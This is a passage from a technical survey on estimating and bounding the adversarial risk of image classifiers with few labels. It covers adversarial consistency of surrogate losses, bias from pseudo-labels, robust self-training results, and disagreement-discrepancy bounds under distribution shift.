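Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which cross-entropy and classification error give opposite rankings. They computed both values with attacks, so the pairs illustrate the theorems but do not prove that the exact worst-case values also give opposite rankings. An evaluator comparing models should count changes of prediction, even if the search for those changes used cross-entropy.

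### Unlabelled and labelled terms in training

A poor estimate of instability can still be a useful training objective. The finite-sample bound of Zhai and colleagues has an unlabelled part, the instability, and a labelled part, a standard bound on clean risk. Since instability has no useful gradient, the developer replaces it with a surrogate. The bound on adversarial risk still holds if the surrogate is the worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2 and the maximum is computed exactly.

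The bound uses the instability over the whole population, and the theorem does not account for error in estimating it from a finite sample. This matters after training because the developer may have fitted the model to the same unlabelled inputs. Zhai and colleagues mention an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that withstood attacks on almost 100% of its training inputs but fewer than 60% of test inputs. An evaluator should therefore measure instability on unlabelled inputs not used in training.

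### Adversarial consistency

A separate body of theory concerns whether minimising a surrogate also minimises adversarial risk. A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose worst-case loss approaches its lowest possible value also has adversarial risk approaching its lowest possible value. Because this property concerns only the limit, it does not establish how well the loss of one imperfect model estimates its risk.

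The theorems mostly concern two classes, with labels y = −1 and y = +1, and the maximum of the loss φ(y·f(x′)) over x′ in B(x). They require the true label y. Without it, the problem would be trivial, because a model that gives the same output everywhere has no instability.

A loss is convex if its value at the midpoint of two scores is never above the average of its values at those scores. In ordinary classification, a convex loss is consistent exactly when its slope at zero is negative, as it is for the hinge and logistic losses. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no such convex loss is consistent once an adversary can perturb the inputs.

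Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a counterexample in which inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius ε and both labels are equally likely at every point. The best classifier gives the same answer for every input and has an adversarial risk of 50%. A model whose score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n, has an adversarial risk of 100%, because the adversary can move any positive input to the centre and any negative input off it. Each input's worst-case loss is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. For a convex loss, φ(0) is the lowest average loss any model can reach on these data. Training could therefore come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss while the adversary succeeds on every input.

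Convex losses fail to be adversarially consistent because of points where the two labels are equally likely. The average loss of a score α at such a point is ½( φ(α) + φ(−α) ), which is never less than φ(0) when φ is convex. A score of zero therefore minimises the average loss, even though the smallest perturbation can then change the prediction. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if some α makes this average lower than φ(0).

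Two modified losses meet the condition:

- The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)), is 1 for every wrong answer, falls in a straight line to 0 at α = ρ, and stays there. At α = ρ the average cost is ½, compared with φ(0) = 1.
- The shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) with τ > 0, has an average cost that approaches ½ for large α, while φ(0) is above ½. Without the shift, φ(0) would be exactly ½ and the condition would fail.

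In the counterexample, the bad models have a ρ-margin loss of 1, but a constant score of ρ has a loss of ½, so the bad models no longer approach the minimum. However, the ρ-margin loss is harder to optimise because its gradient is zero for wrong answers.

Even a consistent surrogate can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model is right on every input, with a worst-case α of 0.1ρ each time, while another is wrong on 80% of inputs and right by a wide margin on the rest. Their ρ-margin losses are 0.9 and 0.8, so the second model has the lower loss despite its higher risk.

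Frank also studies how fast adversarial risk approaches its minimum. For an adversarially consistent loss, the excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times the excess worst-case loss. Frank also gives weaker bounds for convex losses, but these depend on the data distribution.

Convex losses work for some distributions. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), Frank reports that if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is essentially unique. A classifier lies between two others if it agrees with both wherever they agree, and two optimal classifiers count as essentially the same if every classifier between them is also optimal. In the counterexample, "always positive"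 and "always negative" are both optimal, but the bad model lies between them and has twice their risk, so the optimal classifier is not essentially unique. Frank calls such distributions atypical, which may partly explain why adversarial training with cross-entropy works in practice.

All these results let the model be any function, but a developer chooses from a restricted family. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) describes an earlier proof by Bao and colleagues that convex losses also fail for linear classifiers. That proof concerns calibration, a related property defined by the expected loss at one input at a time. In a restricted family, calibration is necessary for consistency but not sufficient. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extends the negative result to broader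 families. Shah and colleagues show that convex losses also fail when a linear classifier may decline to answer.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, replaces the limit with bounds that hold for any model in a given family. For most families in use, no informative bound exists for worst-case convex losses or the unshifted sigmoid, though one exists for the ρ-margin loss. Zhong also derives smooth multi-class losses from cross-entropy and related losses. Networks trained with these smooth losses were more accurate than networks trained with TRADES in every setting tested, both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

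## Pseudo-labels from another model

Even an accurate estimate of instability leaves out the stably wrong points, and finding those requires labels. If people have labelled only a few inputs, a second model can learn from them and label the rest. A pseudo-label is a label that a model supplies and an evaluator or developer treats as true. Here g is the second model, the labeller, and f, as before, is the model under evaluation. The procedure has five steps.

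1. Train g on the few labelled points.
2. Run g on every input x in the unlabelled pool and keep its answer, g(x).
3. If f(x) ≠ g(x), count x as an adversarial error without any search.
4. Otherwise attack f at x, and count x if the attack finds an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ g(x).
5. Report the share of the pool that counts.

The labeller receives only unperturbed inputs, so it has to be accurate but doesn't have to be robust.

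### The bias formula

The split of adversarial risk into instability and a stable remainder holds for any label, including g(x). With an attack that finds every unstable point, the procedure therefore measures

instability + P( x is stable and f(x) ≠ g(x) ).

Subtracting the true adversarial risk removes the instability:

bias = P( x is stable and f(x) ≠ g(x) ) − P( x is stable and f(x) ≠ y ).

Pseudo-labels therefore matter only on stable points.

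Some stably wrong points appear in both terms, namely those on which g disagrees with f, and they cancel even if g's own answer is wrong too. What remains is

bias = P( x is stable, f is right and g is wrong ) − P( x is stable, f is wrong and g(x) = f(x) ).

The estimate rises with every right answer that the labeller contradicts and falls with every mistake that it repeats.

In the worked example, 4,500 of 10,000 inputs are stable, f is wrong on 360 of those, and the true adversarial risk is 58.6%. The table compares three labellers. One is f itself. The other two are each wrong on 10% of the stable points. One of these errs independently of f, with its mistakes spread evenly over ten classes, and the other repeats 300 of f's 360 mistakes.

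| Labeller | Right answers contradicted | Mistakes repeated | Estimate | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0 | 360 | 55.0% | −3.6 |
| Independent | 414 | 4 | 62.7% | +4.1 |
| Shares f's mistakes | 150 | 300 | 57.1% | −1.5 |

When f supplies its own pseudo-labels, the procedure is the same as the attack on predicted labels. An independent labeller almost always pushes the estimate up, because f is right on most stable points and so the labeller's mistakes there mostly replace correct answers with wrong ones. The labeller that shares f's mistakes is exactly as accurate as the independent one but biases the estimate downward, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the bias. The downward bias is smaller only because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

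The bias can't exceed the labeller's clean risk in either direction, because both terms of the formula count stable points on which g is wrong, and no point belongs to both. When f is its own labeller, this gives the earlier upper bound, instability plus clean risk. A labeller that is more accurate than f gives a narrower range. Such a labeller is realistic when f is a robust model, since robust training often lowers clean accuracy. Uesato and colleagues cite 96% for ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 87% for an adversarially trained one. But those ordinary models were trained on a full training set. With only a few labels, the labeller will be much worse, and the evaluator has to measure its error on labelled points held out from its training.

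Real attacks add a further bias because they miss some unstable points. A missed point still counts as an error if f and g disagree on it, but not if they agree. Attacking the model's own prediction gives a lower bound on the risk, but using pseudo-labels doesn't, because g may disagree with f where f is right. An evaluator can keep the bound by separately reporting the fraction of points where the attack changed f's prediction and the additional fraction where the attack failed but f and g disagree.

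The number of mistakes f and g share depends largely on how the developer trained f. Two models trained on the same few labelled points are likely to mislabel some of the same inputs. The overlap should be greatest when f is trained on g's pseudo-labels, as in the methods described next. Using g to evaluate such a model is close to evaluating it against its own predictions.

### Robust training with pseudo-labels

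Most of the evidence on pseudo-labels and robustness concerns training. In 2019, Uesato and colleagues introduced unsupervised adversarial training with fixed targets (UAT-FT). They trained an ordinary classifier on a small labelled set, used it to label a larger unlabelled set, and then ran adversarial training on both. They reasoned that robustness requires many inputs, but that a few labels are enough for accuracy on clean inputs.

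They tested this by hiding most of the labels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. UAT++ gave the best results. It combines the fixed pseudo-labels with the label-free penalty of UAT-OT. The robust accuracies below are measured against a 20-step version of FGSM.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra images | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Radius, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 0.01 |
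| Robust accuracy without the extra images | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| With the extra images, unlabelled (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| With the extra images and their true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the unlabelled images raised accuracy by 21.6 points, which is 94% of the 23.0 points gained when the same images had their true labels. On SVHN the share was 91%. Uesato and colleagues claim "over 95%" in their summary, and 97.6% and 97.9% in their results. The last two figures are close to the ratios of the final accuracies, such as 54.1 to 55.5, which don't measure the share of the improvement. The absolute accuracies are probably too high as well, since a larger UAT++ model had 62.18% accuracy under the 20-step attack but only 53.35% under the stronger MultiTargeted attack.

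Carmon and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method, which they call robust self-training. They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the uncurated web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Their final model, trained with the TRADES loss, reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack and 89.7% on clean images, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the published TRADES model. Ordinary training on the same pseudo-labels gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the pseudo-labels improve robustness only in combination with a robust loss. With randomised smoothing, certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on the choice of attack, also rose from 58.6% to 63.8% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255.

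Experiments on SVHN measured how much robust accuracy is lost by using pseudo-labels instead of true labels. Training on the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255. Adding 531,000 more images raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels.

Both groups found that the source of the unlabelled pictures matters. In the test with 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues lost 5.5 points when they took the extra images from the web collection instead of CIFAR-10. In a larger experiment, going from 200,000 web pictures to 500,000 lowered accuracy under MultiTargeted from 53.35% to 48.99%, which they attribute to pictures outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues had trained their selection model with an eleventh class for such pictures, and still gained from using 500,000. The problem is more serious for an evaluator, because the labeller gives every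 picture one of the ten labels, so pictures that belong to none of the classes enter the estimate even though they have no true label.

### How much label noise training tolerates

Uesato and colleagues also measured how wrong pseudo-labels affect training. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half. They trained the labeller on between 500 and 20,000 labelled images from the first half, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. In the second half, they kept 4,000 true labels and replaced the other 16,000 with the labeller's answers. For comparison, they replaced labels with random wrong ones.

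With random mistakes, robust accuracy barely changed between 1% and 20% noise, and it fell by less than 10% when half the labels were wrong. With the labeller's own mistakes, it was roughly flat between 7% and 23% noise, and at 48% the model still beat one trained without unlabelled data by 6.3 points. Even a wrong pseudo-label pushes the model towards one constant answer throughout B(x), which reduces instability. Ordinary training lacks this benefit, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of labeller error. A drop this steep is also evidence that a model inherits its labeller's mistakes.

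Later work found limits to this tolerance on harder tasks. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* that on CIFAR-100, robustness fell by around 20% and clean accuracy by around 30% as the share of wrong pseudo-labels grew from 30% to about 50%. When fewer than 10% of the images have labels, existing methods often start with more than 45% of their pseudo-labels wrong. Wu and colleagues also ran UAT++ on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 46.1% with 10% of the labels, 27.2% with 1% and 11.3% with 0.1%. Their own method uses a better labeller, replaces its hard labels with probabilities and keeps updating them during training. With less than 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 90% of the robust accuracy of a model trained on all of them.

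More recent work has mostly made such training more efficient or extended it to new settings. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, describe adversarial training with pseudo-labels as the state of the art. This training needs a lot of data, and one CIFAR-10 model with about 65% robust accuracy used 100 million generated images. They reached nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabelled data by choosing mainly inputs near the decision boundary. An evaluator can't use such a selection to estimate a rate, because inputs near the boundary are not a random sample and are more likely to be unstable.

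*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies models trained with labels from one domain, such as photographs, for use in another where they have none, such as sketches. Building the training attacks from pseudo-labels instead of the new domain's true labels made almost no difference to the final model's robustness. *C-Score* (2026), which concerns ordinary training without an adversary, cautions that when the unlabelled inputs come from a different population, the labeller's confidence may no longer indicate whether its answer is right, and its mistakes can become systematic. An evaluator who keeps only confident pseudo-labels faces this problem, and discarding the uncertain inputs also probably leaves a pool that is more stable than the original.

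### Good training labels can be bad test labels

The success of pseudo-labels in training does not show that they give an accurate estimate of adversarial risk. Uesato, Carmon, Wu and their colleagues all measured robust accuracy on test images with true labels. They did not check what robust accuracy they would have measured with pseudo-labels instead.

The bias formula suggests that training tolerates much more label noise than evaluation does. A labeller with a 23% error rate did little harm to UAT-FT. If an evaluator used an independent labeller that erred on 23% of the stable points in the worked example, about 952 right answers would be counted as wrong and about 9 wrong answers as right, and the estimate would be 68.0% instead of 58.6%.

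The contrast is starkest in a simple model where both groups proved that pseudo-labels work. Each input has d coordinates and a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction, where μ has length √d. The labeller averages yᵢxᵢ over the labelled examples and classifies an input x by the sign of x's inner product with that average. The final classifier is built the same way from the unlabelled inputs, with pseudo-labels in place of the true labels.

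Uesato and colleagues prove that, if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, a single labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for an adversarial risk of at most 1%, with high probability. Without unlabelled data, any method needs a number of labelled examples that grows nearly as fast as √d. Carmon and colleagues start from n₀ labelled examples, scaled so that the labeller errs on at most a third of inputs on average. With

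288 · n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀)

unlabelled inputs, the final classifier's average adversarial risk is at most 0.1%, provided that ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough. That is 72 times as many inputs as their guarantee for the same method with true labels requires, but the number of labels stays at n₀.

The method works because wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal without changing its direction. If a third of them are wrong, the right ones contribute ⅔·μ to the average and the wrong ones −⅓·μ, leaving ⅓·μ. Carmon and colleagues show that the remaining noise vanishes as the pool grows, so the average's direction approaches that of μ.

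Suppose an evaluator tests this final classifier against the same labeller that supplied its training pseudo-labels. The classifier is stable and correct on almost every input, so almost every mistake by the labeller is counted as a classifier error. If the labeller is wrong on a third of inputs, the estimated adversarial risk is about 33%, although the true value is at most about 0.1%.

### Perturbations that change the true label

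Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, object to giving a perturbed input the label of the original, whether that is a true label or a pseudo-label. They point out that a perturbation can make a picture more ambiguous. For example, everyone might call a picture a cat, but after a perturbation one person in ten would call it something else. If many copies of the picture are perturbed this way and all keep the label "cat", about 10% of the labels are wrong.

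They prove a lower bound on this noise for perturbations that follow the gradient of the true label probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels among N perturbed training examples is at least

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · σₘ/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label on the clean inputs, L bounds how steeply that probability changes near an input, and σₘ and σ_M are the probability's smallest and largest curvature within the ball. The bound is positive only if the clean labels are already somewhat uncertain. With q = 1, as in the cat example, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, so the 10% in that example is an assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem.

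In experiments by Dong and colleagues, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached a best robust accuracy of 47.35% under AutoAttack, but its final accuracy was 41.42%. When they replaced the inherited labels with adjusted probabilities from an earlier robust model, the best accuracy was 49.05% and the final accuracy was 48.80%. These results are consistent with inherited labels being noisy, although softer labels could also prevent overfitting for other reasons.

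For an evaluator, this objection concerns the definition of the risk. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the bias formula holds whether or not a person would relabel x′. Someone who prefers the error-region definition could also use g to label each x′, but g would then have to be robust. If a perturbation led both models to the same wrong label, they would agree and the error would not be counted.

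### Models that fit wrong labels

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, show that wrong training labels can themselves create adversarial risk. Their theorem concerns two classes and a classifier that fits every training label, after chance has flipped each label with probability η. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the training set has at least

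( 8N / (μη) ) · ln( 2N/δ )

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the adversarial risk at radius ρ is at least μ/4. With that many examples, a mislabelled point falls into each of enough well-populated balls. Any other input in the same ball lies within ρ of it, so the adversary can move that input to the mislabelled point and obtain the wrong answer. For 1,000 balls that cover all inputs, 10% noise and δ = 5%, about 850,000 examples guarantee a risk of at least 25%.

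For images, the theorem guarantees almost nothing because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST at a radius of 0.2, the required sample size has more than 500 digits. Paleka and Sanyal show that no general theorem can do much better, yet the effects are strong in experiments with 50,000 images. They suspect that neural networks have tendencies that make the damage worse.

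The kind of mistake also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human annotators' labels, about 9% of which were wrong on CIFAR-10. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on clean labels, while random noise at the same rate did more damage. The human mistakes fell mostly on unusual pictures that few other inputs resemble. A labelling model's mistakes aren't random either, but these experiments don't establish whether they are as harmless as human ones. Paleka and Sanyal also cite evidence that adversarial training does not memorise noisy labels. If so, robust self-training would not meet the theorem's main condition, which would fit the noise tolerance Uesato and colleagues observed.

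This theorem describes harm to the trained model, not to the estimate. If fitting wrong labels has made f fragile, an attack can detect the resulting instability without labels. Fragility in the labeller g alone makes no difference, because nobody attacks g.

### How few labels robust learning needs

The Gaussian theorems cover one convenient distribution. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) ask how many labels a learner needs for the worst possible distribution, given a family of two-class classifiers. Their algorithm also uses self-training. It learns a labeller from the labelled examples, counting every unstable point as a mistake, then uses that labeller to label the pool and runs a robust learning method on the result. The proof uses a special case of the limit on the bias. If a classifier has no adversarial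 risk under the true labels, its adversarial risk under the pseudo-labels is at most the labeller's error rate.

Two measures of the family's richness determine the answer. VC_U is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every combination of labels while holding each label constant over the input's whole perturbation set. RS_U, the robust shattering dimension, relaxes this by allowing a point's "yes" and "no" labels to be held constant over the perturbation sets of two different inputs, as long as both sets contain the point. RS_U is never smaller than VC_U and can be arbitrarily larger.

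If some classifier in the family has zero adversarial risk, a semi-supervised learner needs about VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an adversarial risk of at most ε (here a target error, not a radius). It also needs about as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised learner needs labelled ones, which is at least of the order of RS_U/ε. In an extreme case, a family has VC_U = 0 and RS_U = n. At each input, all the classifiers that are constant over the perturbation set then give the same answer, so the label follows from the assumption that a perfectly robust classifier exists. A supervised learner may still need a number of labelled examples proportional to n, but the number of labels the semi-supervised learner needs does not grow with n.

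The saving in labels shrinks when no classifier in the family is perfect. Let η now stand for the lowest adversarial risk in the family. With about VC_U/ε² labels, the algorithm guarantees a risk of at most 3η + ε. Reaching η + ε takes at least on the order of RS_U/ε² labels in the worst case, even for a learner who knows the distribution of inputs. If the best classifier has an adversarial risk of 10%, the guarantee with about VC_U/ε² labels is about 30%. For some families, no method with only on the order of VC_U labels can guarantee much less than 15%. Attias and colleagues leave open the question of the best achievable guarantee.

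These label counts are for choosing a classifier from a family. An evaluator has one fixed classifier, so the number of labels needed to estimate the share of points it gets stably wrong depends on the precision required, not on how rich the family is.

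## Bounding the error with a worst-case labeller

A hospital that adopts a classifier built at another hospital may have labelled scans from that hospital (the source) but only unlabelled scans of its own (the target). The clean risk measured on the source may be far lower than the clean risk on the target, in which case adding it to the instability no longer gives an upper bound on adversarial risk. Pseudo-labels don't solve this problem, because the labeller's error rate on the target is unknown.

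In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for a pessimistic labelling that agrees with the classifier on the source data and disagrees with it as often as possible on the target data. If the classifier makes few target errors even under this labelling, it probably makes few under the true labels too.

### The disagreement discrepancy

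Let f be the classifier and h any other function that assigns labels. The disagreement discrepancy of h is

Δ(h) = P_T( f(x) ≠ h(x) ) − P_S( f(x) ≠ h(x) ),

where P_T and P_S are probabilities for random target and source inputs. If h always gave the true label, these would be f's clean risks on the target and the source. Therefore

target clean risk = source clean risk + Δ(true labels).

The last term requires target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic, a second classifier that they train to make Δ as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ

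target clean risk ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ).

The evaluator measures the first two terms on n_S labelled source inputs and n_T unlabelled target inputs that were not used in training. The last term accounts for sampling error.

For example, suppose f is wrong on 8% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with f on 3% of source inputs and 14% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 11 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs from each population and δ = 1%, the sampling term is 3.4 points, so the target clean risk is at most 22.4%. With only 68 target inputs, as in the smallest of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets, the sampling term would be 18.7 points.

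An older theory from Ben-David and colleagues (2010) uses the largest change in disagreement between any two classifiers in a family. Its bound has to hold for every classifier in the family at once, so in practice it usually exceeds 100%. It also contains a term that depends on target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg instead hold f fixed and search for only one opposing classifier.

### The critic assumption and how often the bound held

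Without target labels, an evaluator cannot check the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is large enough. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. The argument for it is that the critic is trained to make f fail, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose.

An unrestricted critic could agree with f on everything that looks like source data and disagree with it on everything else, which would give a useless bound of 100%. But a family of critics that is too small may contain none as unfavourable to f as the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of f's internal features or of its logits, citing evidence that such functions can be accurate even after large shifts.

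They tested the bound on shifts in 11 image datasets, with δ = 1%. The table separates models with domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that distinguish source from target. It also includes two simpler estimates. Average confidence uses the model's mean confidence as an estimate of its accuracy, and thresholded confidence counts a prediction as wrong if the model's confidence falls below a cutoff fitted on the source.

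| Method | Ordinary training: at or above true error | Ordinary training: average distance from it | Domain-adversarial: at or above true error | Domain-adversarial: average distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 75.0% | 9.4 points |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 points | 41.7% | 6.4 points |
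| Thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 points | 18.3% | 8.4 points |
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 points | 1.7% | 10.8 points |

With ordinary training, the bound from the logits held about as often as intended, but it differed from the true error by 15 points on average. Thresholded confidence was closer on average but understated the error in 70% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried correcting the simpler estimates by a margin learned from the other datasets. The corrected estimates still missed the intended success rate on the held-out dataset and were less accurate than the critic's bound.

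The failures after domain-adversarial training occur because making the source and target populations indistinguishable also removes critics with a large discrepancy, whatever the true labels are. Such a critic could be used to tell the populations apart. With equal numbers of source and target points, guessing "target" whenever the critic disagrees with f and "source" whenever it agrees is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, so a discrepancy of 40 points would identify the population 70% of the time.

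In the extreme case, training could map target cats to the features of source dogs and target dogs to those of source cats. If both animals are equally common, the features of the two populations match perfectly and the source error can be zero, yet every target prediction is wrong. Any critic that uses only these features has a discrepancy of zero. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) describes such a case, in which two solutions both minimise source error and align the populations but have very different target errors.

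### Losses for training the critic

Disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity, so training the critic requires a surrogate loss. Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy to make the critic agree with f on the source. On the target, they use a loss that falls as the critic's logit for f's label drops below the average of its other logits. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove that this combination is not Bayes consistent with more than two classes. Even with unlimited data and unrestricted critics, minimising the loss need not maximise the discrepancy.

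Suppose an input is r times as likely in the source as in the target. If r is below 1, disagreeing there raises target disagreement more than source disagreement, so the best critic should disagree. With K classes, however, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss agrees with f when r exceeds K/(2K − 2), which is 0.56 for ten classes. With an alternative loss from Ginsberg and colleagues, the threshold is 1/(K − 1), or 0.11 for ten classes. With two classes, both thresholds are 1, so under either loss the critic disagrees whenever r is below 1, as it should.

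When r is between the threshold and 1, the critic agrees where it should disagree, so the discrepancy comes out too small. Suppose 20% of target inputs have r = 0.7. Agreeing on all of them reduces the discrepancy by 20% × (1 − 0.7) = 6 points, which would lower the bound in the example from 22.4% to 16.4%. The bound looks tighter but may be below the true error.

Marchant and colleagues replace the target loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic assigns to f's label. The best value of p is then r/(1 + r), which is below one half exactly when r is below 1. They conclude that the new combination is Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

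The proof has a gap when there are more than two classes, because it assumes that the most probable class must have probability above one half. With ten classes and r = 0.5, the best p is one third. A critic that spreads the other two thirds evenly gives each remaining class 7.4%, so f's label is still the most probable and the critic agrees with f. A critic that puts the two thirds on a single other class has the same loss but disagrees with f. Minimising the new loss can therefore produce the right critic but doesn't guarantee it.

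The evidence for the new loss is therefore mainly experimental. It gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Among models with domain-adversarial training, the bound failed 6 times with the new loss and 13 times with Rosenfeld and Garg's. With both losses, the bound still failed more often than δ allows when δ was small.

Marchant and colleagues found that the new loss also improved a test that warns of harmful shifts, which they ran on heart-disease records with five severity levels. With ten unlabelled patients, a shifted sample had a 90.8% chance of scoring higher than an unshifted one, compared with 82.1% using Ginsberg and colleagues' loss.

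### Adversarially chosen target data

When an adversary chooses the target inputs, we can no longer argue that nobody chose the true labels to make f fail. Marchant and colleagues tested this case by perturbing up to half of the target images within an L-infinity radius of 4/255. Their attack used the true labels and aimed to make f wrong while keeping the critic in agreement with f. They retrained the critic as the attack progressed.

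The table shows three of the 17 source–target pairs. Entity-13 is a set of ImageNet photographs whose target data contains new subgroups of the same classes, such as different breeds of dog.

| Target data | Images attacked | True error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected pictures | 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected pictures | 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
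| Entity-13, new subgroups | 0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Entity-13, new subgroups | 50% | 69.7% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100, spattered pictures | 0% | 30.0% | 84.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, spattered pictures | 50% | 50.7% | 85.6% | 100% |

The attack raised the true error by more than 20 points in each pair but hardly changed the bounds. With a quarter of the images attacked, the new loss gave too low a bound on 2 of the 17 pairs, and Rosenfeld and Garg's loss did so on 6. Part of this advantage comes from the new loss's very cautious bounds, which were 100% for every CIFAR-100 pair even without an attack. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once and advise against reading much into single pairs. Still, the results rule out treating attacked inputs as just another target population and using the critic to bound the error on them.

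### From clean risk to adversarial risk

The critic's bound belongs in the clean-risk term, and instability needs an upper bound of its own. Suppose the worked example's 10,000 inputs now come from the target, with a clean risk of 16%, an instability of 55% and an adversarial risk of 58.6%. The evaluator knows none of these figures, but has the critic's bound of 22.4% on clean risk. Certificates for the same model and perturbation set fail to cover 60.5% of the inputs. Allowing 1.5 points for sampling error at 99% confidence, instability is at most 62%. Together:

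adversarial risk ≤ 22.4% + 62% = 84.4%.

Each bound has a 1% chance of failing through sampling error, so the sum holds with probability at least 98% if the critic assumption is true.

Measured attack success can't replace the 62%, because it is a lower bound on instability. If a weak attack changed only 30% of predictions, the sum would be 52.4%, which is below the true 58.6%. A stronger attack that changed 50% would give 72.4%, which exceeds the true value only because the critic's bound is loose and the sum counts some inputs twice. Without labels, the evaluator cannot tell whether the sum is too low.

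The evaluator could reduce the double-counting by bounding only the errors on certified inputs. Suppose 2% of source inputs are both certified and misclassified, and a critic whose disagreements count only on certified inputs reaches a discrepancy of 4 points. With the same sampling term, at most 9.4% of target inputs are both certified and misclassified, and the bound on adversarial risk falls to 71.4%. This version requires certificates on source inputs as well as target inputs, and a separate assumption about the critic that Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments do not test.

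### Estimating accuracy with an adapted model

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, aim for a close estimate instead of a bound, and they need no source data. They adapt a copy of f, called g, to the unlabelled target inputs and use g as a labeller. The target clean risk of f is at most the rate at which f and g disagree plus g's error rate, which is unknown.

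As with other pseudo-labels, the disagreement between f and g doesn't count the mistakes they share. Suppose f is wrong on 1,600 of 10,000 target inputs. If g corrects 900 of these mistakes, repeats the other 700 and makes 200 new ones, the two models disagree on 1,100 inputs. The estimated error is then 11%, while the true error of f is 16%.

Lee and colleagues compensate by comparing f(x) with g(x + r), where r is the small perturbation that changes g's output most, as in virtual adversarial training. This changes g's label for inputs near its decision boundary, which usually adds disagreements. In the example, 500 more disagreements would make the estimate exactly right, whether or not f was wrong on those inputs. Because f receives only clean inputs, the result estimates clean risk and does not measure f's behaviour under attack.

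The perturbation size therefore acts as a correction factor, which Lee and colleagues adjust for each input using the model's uncertainty, the number of classes, the spread of colours and how far f and g differ. Over 63 shifts, the estimate's average error was 5.15 points with a fixed size and 3.33 points with the adjusted one. The best earlier method also averaged 3.33 points, but it needed the source data. When Lee and colleagues skipped the adaptation and perturbed f's own input instead, the average error on two groups of datasets rose by 3.0 points.

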